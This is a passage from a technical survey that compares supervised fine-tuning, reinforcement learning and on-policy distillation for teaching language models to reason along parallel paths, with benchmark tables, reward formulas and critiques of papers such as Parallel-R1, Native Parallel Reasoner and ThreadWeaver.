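| Stage | Problems | Updates | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start (SFT) | GSM8K | 58 | Copying the example solutions |
| RL on easy problems | GSM8K | 35 | A right answer that contains a parallel block (+1, otherwise −1) |
| RL on hard problems | DAPO | 300 | A right answer, in any format |

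In the second stage, a right answer without a parallel block earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues included this stage because the model used the markers unreliably after SFT alone. The third stage drops the requirement, so the model can stop using parallel blocks if that helps it answer correctly.

This recipe applies to the version with ordinary attention, Parallel-R1-Seen, in which a later path can read the earlier ones. The version with isolated paths, Parallel-R1-Unseen, needed a different recipe. Its cold start took 230 updates, and RL on easy problems lowered its final average from 47.1% to 38.5%. The researchers suspect that what the model learned on easy problems under the special attention mask did not carry over to harder ones, so they left this stage out.

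### How much the parallel format adds

The next table gives accuracy on four benchmarks, with the parallel ratio (the share of answers that contain a parallel block) in the first column. All figures are percentages. The sequential RL model was trained on DAPO without a cold start or parallel markers.

| | Parallel ratio | Average | MATH | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel SFT, Seen | 95.6 | 36.0 | 76.6 | 48.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
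| Parallel SFT, Unseen | 95.6 | 31.7 | 71.5 | 41.7 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| Sequential RL | 0.0 | 45.1 | 83.5 | 63.6 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Parallel-R1-Seen | 27.3 | 48.9 | 86.7 | 70.5 | 19.4 | 19.2 |
| Parallel-R1-Unseen | 13.6 | 47.1 | 82.6 | 69.7 | 18.3 | 17.7 |

Parallel-R1-Seen scores 48.9, which is 12.9 points higher than the model trained only with parallel SFT. But sequential RL, which uses no parallel paths, scores 45.1 and so accounts for 9.1 of those points. Most of the gap between SFT and RL therefore comes from practice on hard problems. The parallel format can explain at most the remaining 3.8 points, which Zheng and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 8.4%.

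Even those 3.8 points may not all come from the parallel format. During its cold start, Parallel-R1 learned from an 8B reasoning model's solutions, which the sequential model never saw. Parallel-R1's prompt also gave detailed instructions on when and how to split, whereas the sequential model's had a single line asking it to think step by step. Parallel-R1-Seen fell to 47.1% without the detailed prompt and to 46.6% without the RL stage on easy problems.

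A sequential model that practised on GSM8K before DAPO averaged 45.3%, so the extra easy problems made little difference by themselves. The experiments still lack a comparison with a sequential model that had its own cold start, trained on ordinary solutions from the same 8B teacher.

A second team has since repeated the experiment with the same starting model in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*. Its averages over the same four benchmarks are 29.0% for parallel SFT, 44.6% for sequential RL, 44.8% for Parallel-R1-Seen and 45.4% for Parallel-R1-Unseen. RL still beats SFT by a wide margin, but the advantage over sequential RL has shrunk from 3.8 points to between 0.2 and 0.8. Solving one more problem on a single AIME paper would raise a four-benchmark average by 0.8 points. The second team used smaller training batches and only 300 of the MATH problems, so the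 experiments aren't identical, but the new results make it doubtful that the parallel format adds much accuracy to ordinary RL.

An online summary of the version that Zheng and colleagues later presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists the same scores for sequential RL and Parallel-R1, but gives the untrained base model 27.2% instead of 6.6%. Base models often fail to format an answer as the checking program expects, so a change of prompt or checker could explain the difference. Parallel SFT improves on the lower base score by 29.4 points but on the higher one by only 8.8, so the choice of baseline affects how useful SFT appears.

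### An unequal test of SFT

Zheng and colleagues take the low SFT scores as evidence that SFT is not enough for advanced reasoning. However, their SFT models trained only on grade-school word problems, for 58 or 230 updates, and were then tested on competition mathematics. Parallel-R1-Seen had the same cold start followed by another 335 updates, 300 of them on hard problems. The SFT and reinforcement learning models therefore differ in the difficulty of their training problems and the amount of training, as well as in the method.

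The researchers also say they chose the cold-start data to teach the SFT models the format, not how to solve the benchmark problems. Their results show that brief training in the format doesn't produce a strong competition solver, which few supporters of SFT would deny. Multiverse's large gain from SFT on hard questions with long solutions shows how much the training examples matter, although that model was eight times larger and was already instruction-tuned.

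A fairer test would train both arms on the DAPO problems. The SFT arm could learn from a stronger teacher's parallel solutions or from the model's own correct solutions, using about as much computation as the RL arm. If RL still performed much better, the case against SFT would be much stronger.

Parallel-R1 begins with SFT, so the comparison is also not strictly between SFT and RL. According to the online summary of the conference version, the model almost never used parallel paths when the researchers left out this cold start. The evidence therefore favours SFT followed by RL over SFT alone, but leaves largely open whether RL could teach a model to reason in parallel without any examples.

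### Rewarding the format

RL gives researchers a choice that SFT doesn't, because they can decide whether to reward the use of parallel paths. On its project page, the Parallel-R1 team describes three schemes, which it tried on the version with isolated paths:

- **Accuracy only.** A right answer earns the reward, whatever its format.
- **Parallel bonus.** A right answer earns 1.2 if it contains a parallel block and 1.0 if it doesn't, while a wrong answer earns −1.0.
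- **Alternating.** In every ten updates, eight use the accuracy reward and two use the parallel bonus.

| | Parallel ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 13.6% | 47.1% |
| Parallel bonus | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| Alternating | 63.0% | 46.8% |

GRPO can magnify a bonus as small as 0.2. If all eight rollouts for a question are right and four of them contain a parallel block, the accuracy reward alone would provide no training signal. With the parallel bonus, the mean reward is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the four parallel rollouts each get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. On questions that the model already answers reliably, training then only pushes it to use the markers. This probably helps explain why the bonus has such a strong effect even when it applies to only a fifth of the updates.

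Zheng and colleagues prefer the alternating scheme because it keeps the parallel format in use with almost no loss of accuracy. However, using parallel paths in 63.0% of answers instead of 13.6% did not raise average accuracy, which suggests that the paths contribute little to accuracy when the model answers.

Parallel-R1-Seen shows a similar pattern, with its parallel ratio falling from 95.6% after SFT to 27.3% after RL. The model may have learned to split only where splitting helps. Alternatively, splitting may seldom have helped, and RL was gradually removing a habit learned during SFT. The parallel paths alone are unlikely to explain the overall gain of 3.8 points. If the 72.7% of answers without parallel blocks were only as accurate as those of sequential RL, the answers with parallel blocks would have to be about 14 points more accurate than sequential ones to produce that gain.

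In APR, by contrast, RL increased the number of threads, probably because each child thread has its own token limit, so more threads allow more search. In Parallel-R1, the paths take up space in the same trajectory as the main reasoning. The online summary mentions a cap of 3,000 tokens on each response, so every extra path would leave fewer tokens for the rest of the reasoning.

Researchers have also started to reward differences between the paths. The team that repeated the Parallel-R1 experiment found that many of its model's paths were nearly identical, so it added a bonus for paths that begin with different tokens. The average of the isolated version rose from 45.4% to 46.4%. The bonus is a crude measure of variety because it depends only on the first token of each path, and the team acknowledges that paths with different openings can still follow the same strategy. Independently sampled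 paths also often reach the same wrong answer on hard problems, which *OPE* (2026) addresses by using outlines to guide the paths.

### From exploring to checking

Zheng and colleagues also tracked where in a trajectory the parallel blocks appeared, dividing the position of each block's first token by the length of the whole solution. The average rose steadily during RL, meaning that blocks came to start later relative to solution length.

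They interpret this as a change in what the model uses parallel paths for. Early in training, the model is weak and uses them to search for a solution. Later, it can usually find an answer in a single line of reasoning, and splitting early only adds chances for error. It therefore solves the problem first, then uses parallel paths to check the result.

They illustrate the change with a problem that asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In ordinary notation, $b + 7$ must divide $9b + 7$. Since

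$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56,$$

$b + 7$ must divide 56 and be greater than 16, so it is 28 or 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

An early version of the model starts parallel paths before it has a solution. One path finds 21 and 49 by a somewhat muddled route, the other makes no progress, and the main text then works out the answer properly. A late version finds the answer, 70, before opening a parallel block. One path notes that the digits must be valid in base $b$, and the other notes that an equation could be solved but the earlier method is simpler. The summary then states that the answer is confirmed.

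Neither late path recalculates anything, and the first contains the mistaken claim that the digits 9 and 7 require a base above 7, when the digit 9 requires a base above 9. In this example at least, the paths do little real checking. The measured rise in the blocks' position is reliable, but it would also occur if the model were moving a useless block to a place where it could do no harm.

### Parallel paths as a temporary phase

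Parallel blocks might help a model become strong, even if they matter less once it is. Zheng and colleagues tested this by training the isolated version for 200 updates with the alternating reward, which kept the parallel ratio high, and then switching to the accuracy reward. After the switch, the parallel ratio fell, but accuracy on AIME25 kept rising and peaked at 25.6%. They describe the parallel format as a scaffold that makes the model explore more varied solutions early on, and say the model retains what it learns from them after it has largely stopped using parallel blocks.

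The first version of Zheng and colleagues' paper reports the 25.6% score on AIME25 as a 42.9% improvement over "the baseline", which the conference version's abstract identifies as sequential RL. That baseline would have to be about 17.9%, but their main results list sequential RL at 14.8%. They most likely compared the highest points of two training curves, in which case the gain is 7.7 points, or a little over two problems on a 30-problem exam.

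Peak scores tend to overstate a method's accuracy, because accuracy on 30 problems fluctuates during training and the highest of many measurements is partly luck. Comparing the peaks of both curves is fairer, but both numbers are still too high. The experiment also doesn't show that parallel paths caused the difference, because anything that made the model's early attempts more varied might have had a similar effect. According to the online summary, the conference version describes the evidence as preliminary and the switch at 200 updates as an empirical choice.

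If the result holds on other models and benchmarks, it would be an argument for RL, because SFT can't easily provide the same benefit. SFT teaches a format so that the model will use it, but this result would mean the format is useful mainly for the experience the model gains while using it. So far, Parallel-R1's main results cover only one starting model and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

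### What the laboratories have disclosed

Large AI companies have also used RL for parallel reasoning, though some reveal much more than others. Google said in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model for hard problems, generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before answering. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says that Google developed new RL techniques to encourage the model to use these extended reasoning paths. A variation of the model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

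Google gave few details beyond that. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Jack Rae of Google DeepMind on parallel chains of thought that can integrate with each other, but notes that the company had not described the RL algorithm. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the technical summary released with the model, which mentions RL on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data as well as a curated collection of high-quality solutions. Google's system therefore seems to combine RL with worked examples of some kind, although the summary does not specify how much each contributed. The later announcement of *Gemini 3 Deep Think* attributes the model's benchmark results to parallel reasoning but does not explain how Google trained the model.

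*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, describes a model that handles large tasks, such as collecting information from many sources, by creating a team of subagents. A subagent is a copy of a model that works on one part of the task and can use tools such as web search. An orchestrator divides the work, starts the subagents and combines their results. It has to decide when to split a task and into what parts, just as a model does when it reasons along parallel paths within one trajectory instead of using subagents.

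Moonshot trains only the orchestrator with RL and keeps the subagents fixed. A team can fail even though most of its subagents did well, or succeed despite a subagent's mistake, so the final result is a poor guide to which subagent deserves credit. Fixing the subagents avoids this problem and makes training more stable. The reward for the orchestrator has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

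The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. Without it, training tended towards what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything through a single agent. The fall in Parallel-R1's parallel ratio under an accuracy reward looks like a version of the same problem. But rewarding the orchestrator for starting subagents can lead it to start many pointless ones, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term measures how well the team completed the task. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, which leaves performance on the task as the only goal.

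Moonshot also limits the time a team may take, which it measures in critical steps. If the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps in stage $t$ and subagent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right).$$

Like token latency, this limit counts only the longest of the parallel parts. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps. The stage then counts as 11 steps. Adding a fourth subagent that needs 5 steps leaves the count at 11, but dividing the ten-step job between two subagents that need 5 steps each reduces it to 7. The limit therefore favours dividing the work evenly over using many subagents.

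On tasks that require a wide search for information, the team was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wanted items it found with the share of its items that were correct, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Kimi's announcement also reports that the reward and the average degree of parallelism increased together during training. This contrasts with Parallel-R1, and the tasks probably explain much of the difference. Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, while a competition problem usually fits into one chain of reasoning.

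These results show that RL can train a large model to coordinate parallel work. Moonshot compared its team of agents with a single agent, not with a team whose orchestrator was trained with SFT, so the results don't show whether RL works better than SFT.

Other teams have worked on coordination between parallel lines of reasoning. In *Rhombus*, Nan, Yi and colleagues (2026) use RL to encourage it, and argue that training must explicitly optimise communication for parallel reasoning to become more accurate and efficient. In *PaCoRe*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released the trained models, training data and full inference software for their system of coordinated parallel reasoning, which lets outside researchers run comparisons that Google's announcements do not allow.

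## The case for combining self-generated examples with reinforcement learning

Some researchers argue that the source of the training trajectories matters more than the choice between SFT and RL. Multiverse learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions as rewritten by Gemini, and Parallel-R1 began with an 8B model's solutions to easy problems, so both had to learn another model's way of reasoning along with the format. These researchers think a model should instead learn the format from text it could have written itself. SFT should make the format reliable, even if accuracy drops, and RL should then raise accuracy.

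The two main examples are the Native Parallel Reasoner (NPR) and ThreadWeaver (Lian et al.). A related method, on-policy distillation, also trains a model on its own text but replaces the reward for right answers with a teacher model's scores.

### Why the source of the text might matter

SFT gives the most weight to the tokens to which the student model assigns the lowest probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. If another model wrote the example, these unlikely tokens include that model's phrasing, its habits of checking and the steps it skips. Most of them should instead belong to the new format if the example is the student's own writing or close to it.

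*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a second problem. A student trained on a teacher's trajectories learns from situations the teacher gets into, which may differ from those it meets on its own. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no examples of how to recover, and its errors can compound over a long trajectory.

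Developers of large sequential models already follow part of this advice. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, An Yang, Anfeng Li and colleagues (2025) prefer to use as few examples and as little training as possible in the cold start, to leave the model room to improve during RL. When they later used SFT to add a mode without long reasoning, they had the RL-trained model write the long-reasoning examples in the training data, so that the extra training wouldn't undo its earlier progress.

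Self-generated examples are harder to use for parallel reasoning, because a model can't write them until it knows the parallel format. NPR solves this with reinforcement learning, and ThreadWeaver solves it with a small set of rewritten examples.

### NPR's three stages

*Native Parallel Reasoner* starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, and uses the same 8,000 problems in every stage.

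The first stage uses RL to teach the model the format. An answer with broken markers is penalised by up to 2 points, while one in a valid format scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The model still writes its paths in sequence and can see the earlier paths when writing each new one. Forcing the format on the untrained model cut its AIME25 score from 47.5% to 17.5%, so the model needed training to use the markers without losing accuracy.

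In this stage, the model learned to write the format without any example trajectories, which bears on a question that Parallel-R1 left open. It probably helped that the starting model was instruction-tuned and could follow a description of the format, whereas Parallel-R1 began with a base model.

The second stage is self-distillation. The model from the first stage answers each problem several times, and a program keeps the trajectories that have both a right answer and a valid format. SFT on these trajectories then trains a fresh copy of the original model, this time with Multiverse's attention mask and position numbers, so that the paths are truly independent. "Self-generated" is a slightly loose term here, because the trajectories come from a version of the student that has already been through RL.

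The third stage is RL with paths that run in parallel. The researchers discard any rollout with a broken structure, so the reward depends only on the answer (+1 or −1). They also change how GRPO calculates the advantage. It still subtracts the mean reward of the group of $G$ rollouts for the same question, but it divides by the standard deviation over all $N$ questions in the batch:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_{N \cdot G})}.$$

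Suppose 7 of 8 rollouts for a question are right. With rewards of 1 for right and −1 for wrong, the mean is 0.75 and the group's standard deviation is about 0.66, so ordinary GRPO gives the wrong rollout an advantage of −2.65. If half the rollouts in the whole batch are right, the batch's standard deviation is 1, and dividing by that instead gives −1.75. Questions on which the rollouts nearly all agree therefore have less influence than under ordinary GRPO. The researchers made this change because removing the badly formatted rollouts leaves little variation within a group.

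Their other change was to remove clipping, a safeguard by which RL algorithms usually stop adjusting a token within an update once its probability has moved too far. The researchers found that clipping could block learning on the markers that open and close paths. To keep training stable without it, they update the model only on rollouts it has just produced.

### Results from a strong and a weak starting model

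The next table gives percentage accuracy for different ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The average covers eight benchmarks, four of which are also shown separately. OlympiadBench contains difficult competition problems, and ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles.

| Training | Average | AIME24 | AIME25 | OlympiadBench | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 60.0 | 47.4 | 64.0 | 80.2 |
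| SFT on Multiverse's data | 50.1 | 46.7 | 42.9 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| Sequential SFT | 58.2 | 52.1 | 37.1 | 56.3 | 72.8 |
| Parallel SFT on self-distilled data | 59.0 | 50.8 | 42.9 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| Sequential RL | 62.0 | 57.1 | 49.2 | 62.2 | 78.9 |
| Parallel RL (NPR) | 65.0 | 63.3 | 50.4 | 63.7 | 81.7 |

All three models trained only with SFT scored below the model they started from, and the one trained with sequential RL scored 1.7 points below it. NPR scored 1.3 points above the starting model. Parallel RL raised the average by 6.0 points over parallel SFT, but 4.7 of those points only reversed the drop caused by SFT.

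The parallel format itself added 0.8 points after SFT and 3.0 after RL. The gain after RL is close to the 3.8 points in the original Parallel-R1 experiment and well above the 0.2 to 0.8 in the repeat of that experiment. NPR beats sequential RL on all eight benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although each method seems to have been trained only once.

The researchers repeated parallel SFT and parallel RL on a weaker model, Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode, which answers without long reasoning. SFT raised its average from 39.9% to 58.9%, and RL raised it further to 64.4%.

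The two models started almost 24 points apart, but were within 0.1 points of each other after SFT and within 0.6 after RL. SFT seems to have pulled both towards the level of its examples, which improved one considerably and made the other worse. This helps explain why SFT looked so effective in Multiverse, which also started from a model that was weak at competition problems.

Part of the weaker model's gain from SFT may also have come from recovering an existing ability to reason at length. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists Qwen3-4B's AIME24 score as 25.0% in non-thinking mode and 73.8% in thinking mode. NPR's full training raised the non-thinking version to 62.5%, still well below the thinking-mode score. The NPR researchers say they avoided thinking mode because standard SFT cannot train it, but Lian and colleagues applied SFT to a thinking model with only a small loss of accuracy.

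NPR is also faster, generating 2.9 to 4.6 times as many tokens per second as the sequential RL model on five benchmarks, compared with 1.3 to 2.4 times for Multiverse. The time to reach an answer falls by the same factor only if NPR uses no more tokens than the sequential model.

### Separating the writer from the problems

Replacing Multiverse's data with self-distilled data raised the average score from 50.1% to 59.0%, which the researchers take as evidence that a model learns better from examples it generates itself. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 10.1 points, but the figures in its results table give 8.9.)

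However, the two sets of examples differ in their problems as well as in which model wrote them. Multiverse's examples answer the s1K questions, whereas NPR's answer a sample from ORZ, a larger collection of problems with known answers. The training schedules also differ, because the Multiverse arm moves gradually from sequential to parallel examples. The benefit is also very uneven, at 21.3 points on OlympiadBench and zero on AIME25.

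The earlier comparison by Lian and colleagues shows the same pattern. On AIME24, Qwen3-8B lost 13.8 points after SFT on Multiverse's examples but only 1.5 after SFT on its own rewritten solutions. The first loss is close to the 13.3 points that NPR's starting model lost on Multiverse's data. But the two training sets Lian and colleagues compared differed in their problems as well as in who wrote the solutions.

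Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on sequential reasoning in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on solutions generated by two models for nearly the same set of mathematics problems. One was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the other was Qwen2.5-7B itself after RL, which resembles NPR's arrangement.

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 50.3% after training on solutions from the stronger teacher and 51.3% after training on solutions from its own RL-trained version. Training on a mixture of 70% self-generated and 30% teacher-written solutions gave a slightly higher score of 51.9%. The source of the solutions made a larger difference on tasks outside mathematics, where self-generated solutions again beat the teacher's and the same mixture was best.

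These results support the idea that a model's own text is good training material. They also suggest that a gap of 8.9 points on mathematics is unlikely to be due only to which model wrote the training text, and that some text from other sources can help. However, Qwen3-14B comes from a model family closely related to Qwen2.5-7B's, so Qwen2.5-7B may learn more easily from its solutions than from DeepSeek-R1's.

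### ThreadWeaver's second round of examples

ThreadWeaver uses two rounds of SFT followed by RL. The first round used 959 of Qwen3-8B's own solutions, which GPT-5 had divided into paths. The resulting model then generated parallel trajectories for about 53,000 problems, and a program kept the 17,491 trajectories that had correct answers and valid structure. The second round used these self-generated examples.

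Lian and colleagues added the second round because GPT-5 identified the independent parts from a finished solution, whereas the student has to choose where to split before it has written the solution. GPT-5 also sometimes skipped or compressed steps that the student would need.

As this account predicts, the student splits its reasoning less often than GPT-5 does and writes longer paths. The examples rewritten by GPT-5 have 6.3 parallel blocks each on average, with paths of 541 tokens, while the student's own examples have 4.0 blocks, with paths of 969 tokens. GPT-5's examples contain 1.35 tokens per sequential step, and the student's contain 1.22.

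In the RL stage, a right answer earns 1 point plus a small bonus for parallelism:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \Big(1 + \min\big(0.5\,\eta,\; 0.2\big)\Big), \qquad \eta = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{longest}}$ is the token latency and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of tokens in the trajectory. If a correct answer takes 20,000 tokens with a latency of 15,000, $\eta$ is 0.25 and the bonus is 0.125. The bonus reaches its limit when $\eta$ is 0.4, and a wrong answer earns nothing, however low its latency.

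For comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with sequential RL on the same problems with the same settings. The average in the table covers six mathematics benchmarks. Minerva Math is a set of university-level science and mathematics questions.

| | Accuracy, sequential RL | Accuracy, ThreadWeaver | Token latency, sequential RL | Token latency, ThreadWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 19,400 | 16,900 |
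| AIME25 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 24,600 | 24,000 |
| MATH-500 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 7,200 | 6,400 |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 10,600 | 7,300 |
| Average of six | 72.2% | 71.9% | 15,100 | 13,200 |

ThreadWeaver is slightly less accurate on five of the six benchmarks, but its average latency is 13% lower. The reduction ranges from 2% on AIME25 to 31% on Minerva Math, where more of the problems contain independent calculations. In a timed test on 50 problems from MATH-500, running the paths on four GPUs instead of one cut the average wait from 162 to 142 seconds.

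The AIME25 results also show that tokens per sequential step, the measure Yang and colleagues used for Multiverse, can overstate a parallel model's speed gain. ThreadWeaver generated 1.18 tokens per step, but it wrote about 27,300 tokens in total, compared with the sequential model's 24,600, so the extra text offset most of the apparent gain.

### What each stage contributed

Lian and colleagues measured their model on AIME24 after each stage. The format column gives the share of trajectories in which every parallel block closes properly. Many failures come from answers that reach the token limit.

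| Training of Qwen3-8B | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0% |
| SFT on 959 rewritten examples | 56.4% | 74.5% |
| The same, then RL | 41.9% | 77.9% |
| SFT on 17,491 self-generated examples | 77.0% | 74.0% |
| The same, then RL | 72.4% | 79.9% |

The second round of SFT made the format much more reliable but slightly lowered accuracy. The accuracy benefit appeared only after RL, which added 5.9 points after training on the self-generated examples and 3.4 after training on the rewritten ones. This is the division of labour between SFT and RL that the third position predicts, although the final difference of 2.0 points is less than one AIME problem.

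RL can deliver most of this benefit without running the paths in parallel. Training that started from the self-trained model but used ordinary sequential rollouts in RL reached 78.4% accuracy, with a latency of 17,300 tokens, compared with 16,900 with parallel rollouts.

Whether the RL formula divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, mattered more than either of these choices. With the division, the full recipe scored 74.8%, 5.1 points lower than without it, and its trajectories were over 40% longer. The result of comparing SFT and RL can therefore depend on how well a team has tuned its RL.

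Self-distillation also blurs the line between SFT and RL, and Lian and colleagues acknowledge that extensive self-training may take over part of RL's role.

ThreadWeaver's first examples had a different effect on weaker models. SFT on the same 959 trajectories took Qwen3-4B-Base, Parallel-R1's starting model, to 32.4% on AIME24, compared with 19.4% for Parallel-R1 after all its RL. The examples came from a larger model in the same family that had already learned to reason at length, so for a base model they are not self-generated. A base model's own text could not have supplied such long reasoning.

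Training on parallel examples led to lower scores here than training on sequential ones. SFT on about 1,000 of Qwen3-8B's ordinary sequential solutions took the same base model to 37.4%. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 45.5% with parallel examples and 55.1% with sequential ones. The paper describes the gap as roughly 5 points for both models, but it is 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B-Base.

So the best source of examples depends on the student. Training on another model's text can help a weak model a lot, but it can harm one that already reasons well. *Native Parallel Reasoner* and ThreadWeaver mainly address models that already reason well. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* starts from a base model and takes its cold-start examples from a more capable one.

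### On-policy distillation

Self-distillation keeps or discards a whole trajectory, and GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. On-policy distillation gives more precise feedback. The student generates a trajectory, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it.

For a student $\pi_\theta$ and a teacher $\pi_T$, training minimises

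$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_T(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})} \right].$$

This quantity is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on text the student generates. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. In the simplest version, each token's advantage is the negative of its term in the sum. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the advantage is −ln 10, or about −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the advantage is ln 3, or about +1.1.

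Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave the largest penalties to the phrases that started the faulty reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

The three methods then differ in two respects:

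| | Who writes the text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's examples | Teacher | Every token |
| RL | Student | Whole trajectory |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token |

On-policy distillation still needs SFT first because the teacher can score only what the student generates. RL often needs a cold start for the same reason.

### Its measured cost

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares on-policy distillation with RL on an 8B model. Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already been trained with SFT on teacher models' outputs, and used only mathematics and programming questions.

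| | AIME24 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| With RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation was more accurate than RL on every benchmark and used a tenth of the GPU hours. That figure excludes the compute used to train Qwen's teachers, which had been through long RL of their own, so the student indirectly benefited from that earlier RL. The comparison shows that copying a good reasoner in this way takes little compute, but not that a developer without such a teacher could skip RL.

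Thinking Machines Lab obtained a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 examples brought the model to 60% on AIME24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70%. The company extrapolated the SFT trend and estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million examples to reach 70%. On that estimate, distillation used 9 times less computation if the SFT examples already exist and about 30 times less if they have to be generated. Both ratios depend on the trend continuing, which the company calls an optimistic assumption for SFT.

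### When a teacher's scores help

A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) identify two conditions for successful distillation. The teacher's reasoning has to be compatible with the student's, and the teacher has to offer something the student hasn't already learned.

They tested the first condition on a 1.7B base model with two 4B teachers of broadly similar ability: an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model and a base model trained directly with RL. The student learned more from the second teacher, whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's from the start. The overlap with the first teacher caught up later in training, but the student's accuracy with that teacher remained lower.

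The student in the second condition was a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A 7B teacher with the same training helped only a little, even though it scored higher than the student. The same teacher produced much larger gains after further RL. In these experiments, distillation gave the student a new ability that RL had created in the teacher.

Their most revealing test used a 1.5B model that had improved through RL as the student and its own pre-RL version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what RL had added. It fell to the same level with a 7B teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. On-policy distillation therefore copies the teacher's way of reasoning, whether or not that way is an improvement.

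When the student and teacher differ too much, Li and colleagues recommend a short round of SFT on the teacher's trajectories first. This qualifies the third position, since training on some text from another model can prepare a student to learn from its own text.

These experiments all concern sequential reasoning. With parallel trajectories, an ordinary sequential teacher would likely give very low probabilities to the markers that open parallel paths, so its scores would train the student to stop opening them. A useful teacher would first have to be trained on the parallel format, with SFT, RL or both.

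### Combining specialists in 2026

In 2026, on-policy distillation became a standard part of training large models, mostly to combine specialist models. *MOPD* (2026) extends the method from one teacher to several, choosing the teacher by each prompt's subject. The usual alternatives are to run RL on all subjects at once or on one after another.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe. Its developers trained twelve specialists, each with SFT and then RL in its own field, and then trained a single student by having the specialists score its answers. *Motif 3* (2026) does the same with seven specialists, starting from a general SFT model and giving no reward for right answers during distillation. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported merging two experts, one for reasoning and tool-using tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

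These recipes give each training stage much the same role as NPR and ThreadWeaver do. SFT provides a starting point, RL improves performance where a program can check the result, and a final stage trains the student on its own text. A model specialised in parallel reasoning could in principle serve as one of the teachers.

This approach may work less well on long trajectories. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores become less reliable later in a trajectory, and that training becomes unstable at the late tokens first. A reward for the final answer gives less detailed feedback but doesn't depend on the teacher's judgement of a long and unfamiliar text. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the training method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, can combine the two by adding the teachers' token-by-token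 scores to an ordinary RL reward for the outcome.

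## What each method costs

Zheng and colleagues object to SFT partly because of its cost. They describe pipelines like Multiverse's as complex and computationally intensive, and present RL as more scalable. The published figures only partly support this. A developer has to pay for examples or rollouts, weight updates and engineering. SFT on a teacher's text also requires someone to have trained the teacher. Most papers report only one or two of these costs, so a method can look cheap when someone else has paid its largest cost.

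### Making the examples

Fine-tuning Multiverse took three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. This figure excludes generating the original chains of thought with larger models and rewriting them with Gemini in five steps, including any repeats after a failed check. Yang and colleagues don't report how much text the rewriting took, and they thank Google for Gemini credits.

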